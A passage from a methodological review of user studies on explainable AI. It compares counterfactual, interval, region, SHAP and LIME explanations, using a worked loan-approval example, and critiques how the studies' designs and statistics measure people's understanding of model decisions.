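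In the first of four experiments, 177 people rated the helpfulness of the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new ones. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy more than causal explanations in the second experiment, where people made the decisions themselves instead of predicting the app's. None of the four experiments included a group without explanations, so they can't show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

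Familiarity with the topic helped people only when the app was right. In the first two experiments, people were more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals. In the other two, the app's decisions and explanations were wrong, and people were less accurate about alcohol, both when predicting the app and when deciding for themselves. Their existing beliefs about drinking apparently made it harder to learn what the faulty app did. An experienced auditor could have the same difficulty with a loan model that behaves oddly, and the bank most needs the auditor to anticipate that odd behavior.

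### Points and intervals for house prices

A point counterfactual gives one exact alternative, such as a debt ratio of 34, while an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both types with SHAP attributions, which the paper calls feature importance scores, and with no explanation. The 236 online participants worked with Dutch house prices and a model that used ten features, including living area, garden size and year of construction. Each counterfactual showed which changes to a house's features would make the model predict a price 50,000 lower.

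According to the methods section, Röber and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a single format, so comparisons between formats are between different groups of roughly 60 people each. The abstract describes the design as within-subjects, which would mean that everyone saw every format.

| Block | What people saw | Task | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | House, AI's price, explanation | Estimate the true price | Error lower by 0.164 with intervals (p < 0.05), 0.123 with points (p = 0.079) and 0.097 with SHAP (p = 0.163) |
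| 2 (20 houses) | House only; AI's price and explanation afterwards | Estimate the true price and the AI's price | No significant differences |
| 3 (30 houses) | House only, with three features hidden in half the trials | Let the AI estimate the price or do it oneself | Intervals led people to choose the AI more often, but only with all features visible |

The figures for the first block are in standard deviations, after a transformation that makes the errors closer to normally distributed. The paper labels the 0.164 as feature importance, but the p-value next to it belongs to intervals, so this is evidently a misprint.

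Röber and colleagues found that intervals were significantly better than giving no explanation, while points and SHAP were not. They write that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals, but the results don't show that intervals are better than points. The gap between the two in the first block is 0.041, well within the margin of error, and Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the explanation types.

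Even the advantage over the control group may not be statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. The p-values for points and SHAP imply a standard error of about 0.07. If the standard error for intervals is similar, their p-value is about 0.02, slightly above the corrected threshold of 0.017.

#### Does the first block measure understanding?

People could see the AI's price in the first block, so explanations that made them follow it more closely would reduce their error even if they learned nothing from the explanations. The model explained 77% of the variation in prices on new houses, so someone who copied its price every time, without reading any explanation, would have a typical error of about 48% of the standard deviation of house prices. Röber and colleagues nevertheless treat a smaller error in this block as a sign that people understood the model better.

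The third block suggests that this may have happened, since the interval group also chose the AI more often than the control group. Following the AI was often sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The estimated effect multiplies the odds of choosing the AI by about 54. It may be this large because many participants chose the same option on nearly every trial, which inflates such estimates, so it is a poor guide to how much the average person's behavior changed. The effect also disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden, and all the groups then relied on the AI more than half the time.

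The second block is the real test of prediction, because people had to estimate the AI's price without seeing it or an explanation. No explanation format helped, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that little understanding carried over. Measuring how far people's answers in the first block were from the AI's price, as well as from the true price, would help to distinguish copying the AI's price from understanding the model.

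### Explained cases near the decision boundary

Another way to show people where a model changes its prediction is to explain several real cases close to the boundary. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues did this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) with 46 people who had experience in data science, 24 using LIME and 22 using SHAP. A neural network sorted homes in Boston into low, medium and high prices using five features. The researchers renamed these F1 to F5 after people in a trial relied on their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate".

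Participants first saw explanations for three low-priced homes and were asked about two new ones. SHAP users scored 8.18 on a home far from the decision boundary and 5.55 on one close to it, a significant drop. LIME users scored 5.42 on the far home and 6.00 on the close one. There was only one home of each kind, so the drop may be due more to the particular homes than to their distance from the boundary.

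Participants then saw one explained home from each price class and predicted the model's output for two new homes that it had misclassified. Across both methods, 35 of 92 answers (38%) were right, little better than picking one of three classes at random. Next, Jalali and colleagues added explanations of more homes near the boundary, some classified correctly by the model and some incorrectly, and asked the same questions about the same two homes. Then 54 of the 92 answers (59%) were right. LIME users' correct answers rose from 20 to 31 out of 48, and SHAP users' from 15 to 23 out of 44.

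Jalali and colleagues recommend on this basis that explanations include counterfactual examples. The improvement is large, but nobody answered the questions a second time without the additional material, so practice could account for some of the gain. One participant said that in the earlier task they hadn't known how to use the charts for the first home but did for the second. The additional material also combined examples, attributions and the model's mistakes, and the examples were other homes near the boundary, not altered versions of the home in question. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing cases near the boundary than for counterfactual explanations.

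The interviews revealed some display problems that are easy to fix. The SHAP charts used a different scale for each home, so a feature with a tiny contribution could have a long bar. LIME gave different ranges for the same feature in two homes of the same class, which people saw as a contradiction. Six SHAP users said the information about misclassified homes had confused them more.

### The nearest change or a realistic one

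The smallest change that flips an outcome can produce an unrealistic case, so some methods accept only counterfactuals that resemble the data. Kuhl and colleagues expected these to teach people more, because they would show how the data are distributed.

They tested this with a game in which 100 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site fed a pack of aliens. Participants chose quantities of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank. After every two feedings, the game showed them their choices and what would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest combination that worked. The other group saw the closest one that also appeared in the model's training data. Based on the dataset's figures, that data included at most a third of the possible plant combinations.

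Under the hidden rule, more of plant 2 made the pack grow, but only with one or two units of plant 4 or at least four units of plant 5. The remaining plants had no effect. Contrary to what Kuhl and colleagues expected, people learned better from the closest changes. The two groups reported no difference in their experience in the survey that followed, so asking people which kind they preferred would not have revealed the difference in learning.

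The loan example suggests why. Our applicant's nearest counterfactual changes only the debt ratio, from 40 to 34, which isolates the effect of debt. If the software could offer only past applicants, it might offer the approved neighbor with an income of 46, a debt ratio of 36 and four years in the job. That neighbor differs in three features, so the comparison doesn't show that the lower debt accounts for 0.20 of the 0.34 rise in the score. Kuhl and colleagues give a more psychological reason. People tend to find an alternative plausible when it is similar to what happened, so the closest changes may have seemed more plausible.

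This result may not carry over to loans. Players didn't know which mixtures of alien plants were unusual, so they couldn't tell when a counterfactual was unrealistic. An auditor would notice if a counterfactual said that a 20-year-old would have been approved after 15 years in the same job. The game also rewarded people for finding inputs that produce a good result, and a counterfactual gives them one. Predicting the outcome of a given input is a different task. For a bank, a reasonable compromise would be to use the smallest change that doesn't create an impossible combination.

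### Points and regions

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether people can predict more of the model's decisions from a region than from a point. Like an interval counterfactual, a region gives a range for each feature, and the model approves every application that falls within all of the ranges.

For our applicant, one such region is an income of 45 to 60, a debt ratio of 20 to 34, three to ten years in the job and no late payments. The worst case inside it, with an income of 45, a debt ratio of 34 and three years in the job, scores exactly 0, which is enough for approval. Someone who reads the region knows that the bank will approve an income of 47 with a debt ratio of 33. Someone who sees only the point would have to assume that a little more income and a little less debt won't lower the score.

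VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 people in the United States rejected loan applications, each explained by a counterfactual point or region. The explanations were presented as a table of numbers, a written sentence or a set of number lines. The model was a forest of decision trees with four features: applicant income, co-applicant income, loan amount and loan term. Participants answered twelve questions with the explanation in view. Four asked which change would most likely get the application approved, four asked for the decision on a new application, and four asked which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a rejection if it changed slightly.

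People shown regions averaged 9.24 out of 12, while people shown points averaged 5.46. Those shown regions scored higher on all three types of question and also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a better understanding of the model. Presentation style did not significantly affect understanding, though people finished the questions in about 6 minutes with number lines and about 8 with written sentences.

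Much of this gap comes from how VanNostrand and colleagues wrote the questions. If they counted any answer on the right side of accept or reject as correct, guessing would score about 4.3, so the point group would have done barely better than chance. For the last type of question, they altered an application to fit the explanation and then moved one feature close to the end of its approved range. People given a region can see which value is near the end of its bar, but people given a point have no bar from which to work out the answer.

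A region can also end well before the point where the model changes its decision. An applicant with an income of 55, a debt ratio of 33.5, six years in the job and no late payments is near the edge of the loan region, which ends at a debt ratio of 34. But this applicant scores 0.725, so the bank would approve them even with a debt ratio of 48. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the region's edge that the bank's decision is sensitive to a small change in this applicant's debt. The bank also approves an applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 36 and three years in the job, who is outside the region.

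The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people can read a region and use it correctly, though four simultaneous ranges could have confused many of them, and that a point gives them too little information. It doesn't show that regions help people understand the model better once the explanation is gone. When Röber and colleagues removed the explanations in their second block, intervals had no advantage. Their intervals covered a tenth of each feature's range, and many regions could be wider than that.

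A region is in effect an if-then rule for the opposite outcome, so it may be as hard to remember as the decision trees in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment.

In their comments, 45 of the 125 participants who saw points described judging whether an application was close to the suggested values. This is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of the boundary. Of the 127 who saw regions, 59 described checking whether each value fell within its range.

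Another 69 of the 252 participants could not see why the suggested values made sense, particularly when the suggestion was a lower income or a larger loan. VanNostrand and colleagues had included such cases on purpose and told people to ignore their own assumptions. A few participants began to suspect that the lender was predatory. An auditor could draw the same conclusion from an odd counterfactual and might be right, but the counterfactual alone isn't enough to tell.

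### Control over the software

People might learn more if they could use the settings of software like DiCE to test their own ideas about the model. Earlier comparisons of interactive and static explanations don't show whether this is true, because the interactive versions usually contained more information too.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students from technical subjects at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology 30 minutes with the same ten cases, described by features called A to E. The students could generate sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. In one group, the settings for generating them were fixed, and in another, the software changed the settings at random each time. In the third, students used sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

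| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Cases selected plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students with sliders explored twice as much as those with fixed settings and found the task more demanding and frustrating. They understood the model no better and rated their own understanding lower. Kölmel and colleagues suspect the students spent their effort operating the sliders and used them to exclude features and so simplify the task.

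With about 21 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The data are compatible with the sliders having an advantage of up to about 0.6 points out of 10 or a disadvantage of up to 1.2. The material was also simple, and a person who doesn't know what A to E stand for has few ideas to test. An auditor with a specific suspicion, such as that the bank's model ignores income below some level, would have a reason to freeze the other features.

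Only some of the ten points were for predicting the model. Three questions were about the outcome for new cases, and two were about which change would reverse an outcome. The remaining points were for identifying the features that matter. The published averages for the first two types of question appear to be swapped, since the average listed for the two-question part is 2.45. If so, students predicted about 2.4 of the three new cases correctly, with little difference between groups. Every group saw counterfactuals, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of that success was due to them.

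### When to choose counterfactuals

Counterfactuals are the natural choice for predicting how the model will respond to a change in a particular case. An auditor who must say what the bank will do if rejected applicants reapply with less debt needs to know where the decision flips for those applicants, which attributions don't reliably show. There is little reason to prefer counterfactuals for predicting decisions about unrelated applicants. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Röber and colleagues' second block, where neither kind of counterfactual beat SHAP or no explanation. Hase and Bansal's path to the decision boundary, a kind of counterfactual, did no better than LIME.

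If the auditor can keep the explanation on screen, the bank should use regions instead of points, provided its software guarantees the outcome everywhere inside the region. VanNostrand and colleagues warn that several methods lack this guarantee. Their own method has it, but they used it on a forest of decision trees and would like to see such methods for more kinds of model. The display should also make clear that an application outside the region may still succeed, since people could easily mistake the region's edge for the model's cutoff.

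If only counterfactual points are available, the bank should start with the smallest possible change to one or two features and rule out impossible combinations. Showing several points may also help. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people understood the model better with several counterfactuals than with one. The bank should also disclose facts about the model that let readers generalize from a point, as Günther and colleagues suggest. It should set the software's options in advance, unless the auditor has a particular hypothesis to test.

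Any pilot should include a group that sees the altered cases as ordinary examples, with the model's decisions but no "if" sentences. If that group predicts the model just as well, the bank can get the same result by showing auditors more decisions near the boundary. Loan officers who decide on applications themselves need a separate test, because Celar and Byrne's results differed between predicting an app's decisions and making the decisions oneself.

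## Helping people answer questions about how the model works

An auditor who has noticed that the bank rejects most people with high debts can predict many of its decisions without knowing how the model treats income. But a regulator who reviews the bank's lending policy needs to know which features the model uses, and how much and in which direction each one moves the score. Researchers test this knowledge with comprehension questions, but they don't agree on which questions to ask.

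### Four formats and a control group

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four explanation formats with a control group that saw only the model's prediction. The formats were feature importance, feature contributions (an attribution), nearest neighbors and counterfactuals. Few experiments include both feature importance and feature contributions, which people can easily confuse. The table shows both for the loan model.

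| Feature | Importance across all applicants | Contribution for our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Debt ratio | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Years in job | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Late payments | 0.60 | +0.60 |

A feature's importance here is the absolute value of its weight times its standard deviation (10 for income, 10 for debt ratio, 3 for years and 1 for late payments). There are other definitions, but any measure for the whole model is the same for every applicant. Someone who saw only the importance column would learn that late payments count the most, but not that a clean record helped this applicant.

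Wang and Yin ran the comparison on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce/fir was the main type of tree in an area. They chose these tasks because people feel differently about them. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about recidivism.

All participants first answered questions about their familiarity with the task and their knowledge of technology and algorithms, then went through a tutorial. Next, they worked through 32 cases. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and made a final prediction. At the end, they answered factual questions about the model, rated their own understanding, and could comment freely.

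#### Understanding, uncertainty and trust

Wang and Yin say an explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognize when it is uncertain, and help them trust it to the right degree.

The factual questions at the end measure understanding. By then, the control group had also seen the model's predictions for 32 cases, so people given an explanation had to learn something from it beyond what those predictions showed to do better than the control group.

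Wang and Yin tested people's awareness of uncertainty by including cases where the model had high confidence and cases where it had low confidence. If the loan score works like the score in a logistic regression, our applicant's −0.30 means that the model is 57% confident in the rejection. An applicant with an income of 35, a debt ratio of 42, two years in the job and one late payment scores −1.50, which means 82% confidence.

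The formats differ in how much of this a reader can detect. An attribution shows the totals, and that our applicant has one large contribution in their favor while the other has none. Counterfactuals show how far each applicant is from approval. Our applicant needs to cut the debt ratio by 6 points and the other by 30. Neighbors give a rougher clue, since one of our applicant's three neighbors got a loan. Importance gives no clue, because it is the same for both applicants.

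An explanation should help people treat the model's confident and unconfident predictions differently. If it makes them follow the model 10 percentage points more often on both, it has made them more compliant but no more aware of uncertainty.

The third aim is calibrated trust. Wang and Yin distinguish appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust, which correspond to overreliance and underreliance.

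#### What attributions achieved

Feature attributions met more of the three aims than the other formats on the recidivism task, but many formats met none of them on the forest task.

The following year, Wang and Yin's *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reported three experiments and added a more complex model. Attributions still met more of the aims for decisions that people knew more about.

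In a weighted sum, a careful reader can work out the weights from the contributions and know almost everything about the model. This doesn't work in a complex model, because the same feature value can contribute different amounts in different cases. If attributions still helped people with a complex model, the benefit probably didn't depend on exact arithmetic. People may have relied mainly on the signs of the contributions and on which bars were longest.

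Attributions met more of the aims than the other formats did, but not necessarily all three. A bank that cares only about catching wrong predictions needs the result for that specific aim.

### Does knowing the subject explain the difference?

Wang and Yin conclude that the effects of explanations differ greatly between tasks that people know well and tasks that they don't. This is plausibly because someone who reads that a defendant's previous convictions raised the predicted risk can compare this with what they already believe. It will make sense to them, and they may remember it or notice when a contribution looks odd. Most people have no opinion on whether a steep slope favors spruce, so a bar showing that it does gives them one more isolated fact to memorize.

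But the two tasks differ in many other ways that could change how much an explanation helps. One is about people and the other about land, the datasets have different features, and one outcome may have been easier for the models to predict. Participants may also have held stronger views about crime than about trees, making them more reluctant to change their first answers about crime.

The 83% figure also measures how much people think they know. Someone can be confident but wrong about what makes people reoffend, and an attribution that matches their beliefs may please them without teaching them anything. Celar and Byrne's experiments with alcohol and chemicals suggest a similar problem, since familiarity with the topic made people do worse when the app was wrong.

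Sample size may also explain part of the gap, since some formats could have failed on the forest task only because fewer people took part. If Wang and Yin divided participants evenly, each format had about 156 people on the recidivism task and 112 on the forest task. For an outcome with one score per person, the recidivism experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between two groups, and the forest experiment a 67% chance.

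A significant result on one task and a nonsignificant one on the other also doesn't prove that the effects differ. Suppose that an attribution raised understanding by 0.35 standard deviations on recidivism and 0.10 on forest cover. With these group sizes, the recidivism result would be significant (p = 0.002) and the forest result would not (p = 0.45). The difference between the two effects would be 0.25, with a standard error of 0.175 (p ≈ 0.15). To claim that subject knowledge changes how much an explanation helps, a researcher has to test that difference directly.

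Some results could also be false positives, since each experiment made at least twelve comparisons with the control group (four formats for each of three aims). Chance is a less convincing explanation for the attributions result, because attributions came out ahead again in the experiment with the complex model.

A cleaner test of familiarity would keep the data and the model fixed and change only the feature names. One group would see "debt ratio" and "late payments", and another would see "factor B" and "factor D", much as Jalali and colleagues renamed the features in their housing study. If attributions helped only the group with the real names, prior knowledge would be the best explanation. If they helped both groups about equally, something else would have to explain the difference between the crime and tree results.

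Until someone runs that test, the recidivism result is the more relevant of the two for the bank, because its loan officers know a lot about debt and income. That result favors attributions. A team that wants to explain a model of soil chemistry to the public has much less reason to expect any format to work.

### Questions that one format answers directly

An explanation format can score well on comprehension because it shows the answer on the screen. The table lists five questions a researcher might ask about the loan model, each of which could be taken as a test of understanding.

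| Question | Format that displays the answer |
|---|---|
| Which feature lowered this applicant's score the most? | Attribution |
| Which feature counts the most across all applicants? | Importance |
| What debt ratio would have got this applicant approved? | Counterfactuals |
| How did the bank treat the most similar past applicant? | Neighbors |
| Does an extra year in the job add the same amount for everyone? | None |

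People given attributions would score higher on a test with only questions like the first, and people given counterfactuals would do better if all the questions were like the third. Neither result would show that they understood the model better. Some readers could still work out an answer that their format doesn't display. For example, a careful reader of an attribution could calculate a feature's weight.

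The last question, about how the model works, is the most demanding, and no format contains the answer. For the loan model, the answer is yes, because the score is a sum. A reader couldn't know this from one attribution, but could start to suspect it after seeing several in which the contribution from years in the job always changes by 0.10 per year.

Researchers have no standard list of questions for testing whether people understand a model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues describe how much earlier definitions of understanding vary. Cheng and colleagues counted people as understanding a model if they could recognize each feature's influence and predict how the output would change with the inputs. Bell and colleagues asked people to anticipate the output or pick the most important feature. In their study of counterfactuals, Bove and colleagues asked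 whether people could recognize that the information was counterfactual. "Understanding" scores from these studies therefore aren't comparable with one another.

This makes the result on understanding the hardest of Wang and Yin's three to apply elsewhere, because the other two aims concern decisions, which are the same for every group. A fair comprehension test for the bank would include equal numbers of questions that suit each format, plus some that suit none, and would report the results for each kind separately. The bank could then give the most weight to the questions its staff face. If call center staff only have to tell applicants which debt ratio would have been enough, a format that prints the answer is what they need.

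### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can understand everything in an explanation and still form false beliefs, because they also draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual, which lists the features whose values have to change. A reader may assume that these are the most important features in the model. In the loan model, this would be wrong. Our applicant's counterfactuals list debt, income and years in the job but not late payments, even though one late payment lowers the score as much as 12 extra points of debt.

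Xuan and colleagues tested how often people misread explanations in an online study with 200 participants. They used four formats: feature importance, counterfactuals, a plot of the decision surface, and a display of the model's architecture. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree. Both are simple enough to read directly, so the explanations were accurate and any false beliefs came from misreading them.

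A decision surface is a map of the model's outputs. For the loan model, it could have income on one axis and debt ratio on the other, with a line between the approvals and the rejections. For people with three years in the job and no late payments, the line passes through a debt ratio of 34 at an income of 45 and a ratio of 38 at an income of 50. For people with one late payment, the line at an income of 45 drops from 34 to 22. The map is simple to use, but a reader could easily apply one group's line to everybody.

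Each participant judged two statements about each explanation, one on information that the explanation gave and one on information that it left out. The second statement tested whether people knew that the information was missing. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, how easy each explanation was to understand, and whether it had enough detail.

With all four formats, people found it easier to identify the information that was there than to recognize what was missing. They were significantly more likely to understand the information in feature importance and decision surfaces than in counterfactuals and model architecture, but they also misread feature importance and decision surfaces more.

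People who correctly understood the information in an explanation were more confident than people who didn't. But for information the explanation lacked, the people who misread it were more confident than those who recognized its limits, so a bank can't find the misreadings by asking its staff how sure they are.

#### Why the easy formats mislead more

Xuan and colleagues believe that people are less alert to the limits of explanations that seem easy. They connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they understand things far more deeply than they do. For example, a bar chart of four features can seem like a complete account of the bank's reasoning.

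People may also simply agree more readily with statements about an explanation they find clear. Here are two invented formats:

| | Accept a statement that the explanation supports | Accept a statement that it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Format A | 85% | 60% |
| Format B | 65% | 35% |

Format A looks both easier to understand and more misleading only because people who see it are more willing to say yes. Signal detection analysis separates people's ability to tell two kinds of statement apart from their general readiness to accept statements, and the scores for ability are nearly identical, 0.78 for format A and 0.77 for format B. A difference in willingness to say yes could also produce at least some of the pattern that Xuan and colleagues found. If so, changing the chart wouldn't help much, but a warning that some conclusions don't follow might.

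The comparison between formats has another weakness. Each participant judged one statement of each kind per explanation, and the statements had to differ between formats. If the false conclusion for feature importance happened to be more tempting than the one for counterfactuals, feature importance would look more misleading because of the wording. Using several statements per format would average out these differences.

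The main finding, that people don't notice what an explanation leaves out, is better supported because it held for all four formats. It also fits earlier work that Xuan and colleagues cite, in which Chromik and colleagues found that people who saw attributions for single cases drew conclusions about the whole model. Xuan and colleagues also found the reverse error, where people drew conclusions about single cases from descriptions of the whole model. In the loan example, someone would make this error by reading that late payments count the most in the model overall and telling our applicant that they caused the rejection.

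### Whether people see that the contributions add up

SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting score, a property called additivity. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without a background in AI understand additivity, and whether a more elaborate chart helps.

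They compared three charts. A bar chart shows one bar per feature, extending left or right from zero. A waterfall chart starts each bar where the previous one ended. For our applicant, the bars would run from 0 down to −0.20, on to −0.70 and −0.90, then back up to −0.30. A force plot puts all the contributions in a single strip, with the negative ones (0.90 in total) on one side, the positive ones (0.60) on the other, and the prediction where they meet.

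The model, a large set of decision trees, predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the number of rooms, the crime rate and the tax rate. Each participant used one chart to answer questions about the price of one house, then a different chart for another house. The questions covered the size of each feature's effect, its direction, and additivity. Collaris and colleagues varied the order of the charts and the houses so that neither would favor a particular chart.

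Across two experiments with 546 people, the waterfall chart did no better than the bar chart, even though the questions tested the property that waterfall charts emphasize. Force plots seemed to do worse. Participants' cognitive skills, familiarity with charts and experience with AI did not affect these results, although the researchers had expected experts to benefit from the more complex charts. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts, which are simpler.

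The tentative wording is appropriate. The researchers planned the first experiment for 288 people, which they calculated would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. They could have missed a smaller advantage for the waterfall chart, though a bank would lose little by missing it too. The study also covers only two houses, chosen at random. Because it compares charts of the same numbers, it shows how best to draw an attribution, but not whether attributions teach people more than counterfactuals or rules would.

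#### Additive numbers and additive models

Understanding that contributions always add up can lead people into a new mistake, because the model itself may not be a sum. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' formula with interacting features, the contributions are 6, 6 and 10, and the score is 22. Someone who knows the contributions add up could reasonably expect a score of 12 without the feature that contributes 10, but the actual score is 2.

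Collaris and colleagues list a separate property, which they call actionability: if a feature has a high importance, a small change in its value will affect the score. They say that this holds for LIME, whose numbers approximate the rate at which the output changes, but not always for SHAP. The same kind of bar chart can display either method. For the loan model, the bars would look like this:

| Feature | LIME, fitted to the raw score | SHAP |
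|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| Debt ratio | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Years in job | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Late payments | −0.60 | +0.60 |

Three of the four signs are reversed between the LIME and SHAP charts, although both charts are correct. The LIME bar for income means that more income helps, while the SHAP bar means that this applicant's income is below average. A reader who knows one chart is likely to misread the other. The bank should write the meaning of a bar next to the chart, for example "how much this applicant's income lowered the score, compared with an average income".

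### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation but don't test what they learned from it. *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, took this approach with 280 online participants in early 2024. Their model predicted credit risk from German bank records. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation and rated eight examples.

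A plain explanation had the form "Because X, the prediction is P", where X was the one, two or three features LIME ranked highest. A counterfactual had the form "If X had been different, the prediction would have changed". The third type, a complex counterfactual, described cases where the prediction would stay the same even if certain features were different. For our applicant, it might read "Even if your income had been 49 and your debt ratio 38, the bank would still have rejected you".

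The plain explanations are based on attributions but leave out the numbers and signs, which can mislead readers. If the software picked the two largest contributions for our applicant regardless of sign, the sentence would be "Because you have no late payments and a debt ratio of 40, the prediction is rejection". A reader would wrongly conclude that having no late payments counted against the applicant.

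Participants judged whether each prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The table shows the approximate share of positive answers to two of these questions.

| | Understandable | Detailed enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 70% | 40% |
| Counterfactual | 75% | 40% |
| Complex counterfactual | 70% | over 50% |

The differences between explanation types are statistically significant on both questions. More features made plain explanations easier to understand, made no real difference to counterfactuals, and made complex counterfactuals harder to understand. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people prefer a medium level of complexity.

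The data support this only loosely. Complex counterfactuals always mention at least two features, while the other types sometimes mention only one. People judged 35% of explanations with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three, so part of the advantage of complex counterfactuals on detail may come from the number of features. The published figures also conflict. Explanations with two or three features were reportedly rated understandable in more than 80% of answers, but no combination of type and length gets above about 75%, and an average can't be higher than all its parts. The significance test also assumes independent ratings, but each person gave eight.

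Even with firmer numbers, the bank couldn't tell from the ratings which explanation teaches people the most. Plain explanations and counterfactuals got about the same rating for detail, yet a counterfactual also contains a change that would reverse the decision. The model was right on only 67% of cases, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well strike people as implausible, so it would be rated lower for revealing the model's mistake. The model's accuracy therefore affects what people are rating, although Liedeker and colleagues regard it as unimportant here because they were interested in the explanations.

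Explanations can also improve people's objective understanding without improving their sense of understanding. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which showing people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm had this effect, perhaps because the amount of information overwhelmed them. Together with the confident misreadings in Xuan and colleagues' own study, this means that people can underestimate how well they understand a demanding explanation and overestimate how well they understand an easy one. If both happen, we would expect ratings not to predict accuracy, as Hase and Bansal found.

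Ratings also depend on the reader. Ahn (2025) points to research suggesting that cognitive load and decision-making style affect how people perceive an explanation. A bank that surveys its most analytical employees about a format may therefore learn little about how its customers would react. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people tend to ignore an explanation that annoys them, but they should be paired with a test of knowledge.

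### How to check a design for over-reading

Xuan and colleagues offer their method as a reusable test for other explanations. The designer starts by listing the conclusions a reader can correctly draw from the explanation and the tempting ones that don't follow from it. The table lists both for the loan example.

| Explanation | Conclusion that follows | Tempting conclusion that doesn't follow | The loan model |
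|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Debt lowered this applicant's score more than income did | Income would also lower the score of someone earning 60 | It would add 0.40 |
| Importance | Late payments count the most across all applicants | Late payments caused this rejection | The clean record helped |
| Counterfactual | A debt ratio of 34 would have been enough, with nothing else changed | Debt counts for more than late payments | One late payment equals 12 points of debt |
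| Rule | The bank rejects anyone who meets all three conditions | This applicant would have been approved with a debt ratio just under 40 | The bank would still have rejected a ratio of 36 |
| Neighbors | The bank approved someone with a debt ratio of 36 | Lower debt alone explains that approval | With one year less in the job, the same person would have been rejected |

All of the tempting conclusions in this table are false. A real test should also include some that are true but don't follow from the explanation, such as "the bank never penalizes people for earning more" when the reader has seen only one counterfactual. Otherwise, participants can do well by rejecting any conclusion that sounds too broad, without considering the explanation.

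For each statement, participants should choose between "this follows from the explanation", "the explanation contradicts this" and "I can't tell from the explanation". If each answer is correct for a third of the statements, anyone who always gives the same answer will get a third of them right. The designer can then count separately how often participants draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support and how often they miss ones that it does. Using several statements for each answer would reduce the influence of wording, and the explanation should stay on screen so that participants don't have to remember it.

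The test also needs a control group that sees no explanation, because some people may already think that debt counts for more than late payments. This group can't judge what follows from an explanation, so its participants should say whether each statement is true of the bank's model. The other groups should answer that question as well.

If people read too much into an explanation, Xuan and colleagues suggest stating its limits or adding another explanation that fills the gap. A note on the importance chart could read "This chart describes all applicants. It does not show why the bank rejected you." The designer could show a counterfactual with the attribution, so that readers see that debt isn't the only feature that counts. But adding material can make an explanation less helpful, as the poor results of Hase and Bansal's combined format suggest, so the designer should test the new version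 on people who haven't seen the old one.

Suppose that 60% of readers accept a tempting but invalid conclusion, and the designer hopes that a note will reduce this to 45%. With one such statement per person, a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power, the test needs about 170 people in each group. The designer should also use the same data to check whether the note lowers acceptance of valid conclusions. If it lowers acceptance of both kinds equally, it has made readers more cautious about everything, and the bank needs a clearer note or a different chart.

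## Helping people reject a wrong prediction

A loan officer can understand exactly how the bank's model works and still not know whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. When the model rejects someone who would have repaid the loan, the attribution, counterfactuals, rule and neighbors describe the model but contain no evidence about repayment. To overrule the model with good reason, the officer needs a fact that the model lacks or an explanation that lets them check its prediction.

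Suppose the officer learns that the applicant paid off a car loan last week, so the debt ratio is 30, not 40. With the right figure, the score is +0.20 and the bank should approve. The officer doesn't have the formula, so how useful the new fact is depends on the explanation.

| Explanation | What the officer can work out from a debt ratio of 30 |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | The model would approve, because 34 is already enough |
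| Attribution | The −0.50 for debt would shrink, but only someone who knows that the average is 30 can tell that it disappears |
| Rule | The rule no longer applies, which leaves the outcome open |
| Neighbors | Very little, because none of the three has a debt ratio near 30 |

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to combine with outside knowledge because they give a threshold that people can compare with what they know. But in most experiments, participants see the same features as the model and have little experience of the decision. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of loan approval at 1.83 on a five-point scale. Experiments like theirs mostly test whether an explanation can help people recognize a wrong prediction when they have no additional facts.

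### How selective people have to be

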